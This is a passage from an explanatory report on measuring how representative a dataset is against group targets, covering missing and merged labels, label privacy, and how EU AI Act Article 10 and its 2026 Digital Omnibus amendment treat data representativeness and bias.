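Calculating a dataset's distance from a target requires knowing which group each person belongs to. When some labels are missing, the assessor can report a range. For example, if a dataset has 400 people from A, 300 from B and 300 unlabelled, the share from A is between 40% and 70%, and the distance from a 60/40 target is between 0 and 0.12 bits. With most labels missing, the range would be too wide to be useful. The audit gap also requires group labels, because the auditor needs them in the test data to measure each group's error.

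Coarse labels are a subtler problem because the score looks complete. Suppose the target is 25% from each of four groups, and the dataset has 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the dataset from the target is 0.43 bits. If the builder merges the last two groups, the target becomes 25%, 25% and 50%, the dataset matches it, and the divergence drops to zero. Merging groups can never increase the divergence, so a builder who wants a good score has an incentive to use broad categories. The remedy is to fix the categories in advance and keep them as fine as the records allow.

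Separate reports work better because they can describe what is missing. STANDING Together asks creators to explain any merging of categories and, where possible, to provide the original categories too. It also recognizes that labels can endanger people. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Where the risk is too high, creators should publish totals for each group instead of individual labels. These totals are enough to calculate how far the dataset is from a target, but not to measure a model's error on each group.

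### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, ties the quality of a dataset to its purpose. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups the system is meant to be used on, and take account of the setting, including its geography. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, must look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

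The article doesn't prescribe equal, proportional or equitable allocation. "Representative" sounds most like proportional, but "sufficiently" makes it a matter of degree. In the two-group example, a dataset with 200 people from A and 800 from B matches the population's proportions exactly, yet the model is wrong for 45% of A. A provider that did nothing more than match those proportions would struggle to show that it had taken suitable steps against bias. Its duties to address bias give it a reason to collect more data from A, although the article doesn't require the two groups' errors to be equal.

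The most natural reading is that any of the three allocations can comply if the provider can justify it for the intended purpose. A provider that chooses equitable allocation will probably need to give the most justification, because its dataset may look unrepresentative to someone who only counts records. Learning curves would be good evidence that the extra records were necessary. This flexibility fits the advice from Cai and colleagues, but it leaves an inspector with no figure to check. Yalta and Yalta similarly complain that current rules in general specify what AI systems should achieve but offer little guidance on how to choose and justify the data.

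The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to delay them, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a delay of 16 months, to December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and of 12 months, to August 2028, for the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. So as of December 2026, regulators have not yet had to decide in practice what "sufficiently representative" means.

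EU data protection law generally restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, so a developer may lack the labels to check whether a model works badly for a group. Article 10 originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment has already moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The EU gives the example of biased tools that assess applications for public permits or licences.

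The permission already applies, so that providers can look for bias before the high-risk requirements take effect, but the use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary and the earlier safeguards still apply. A provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work, limit who can see the sensitive records, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. This may be enough for a company to measure errors by ethnic group internally, but it doesn't give a publisher general permission to release ethnicity labels with a dataset so that outsiders can score it.

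The Act judges data against the system's intended purpose, which the provider states, so a provider might try to excuse neglect by defining that purpose narrowly. It could say that a skin-cancer detector is only for people with lighter skin. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the Act's definition of "intended purpose", which limits this tactic by covering advertising and sales material as well as instructions and technical documents. A provider that markets the detector to everyone would find it hard to argue that its data only had to represent people with lighter skin.
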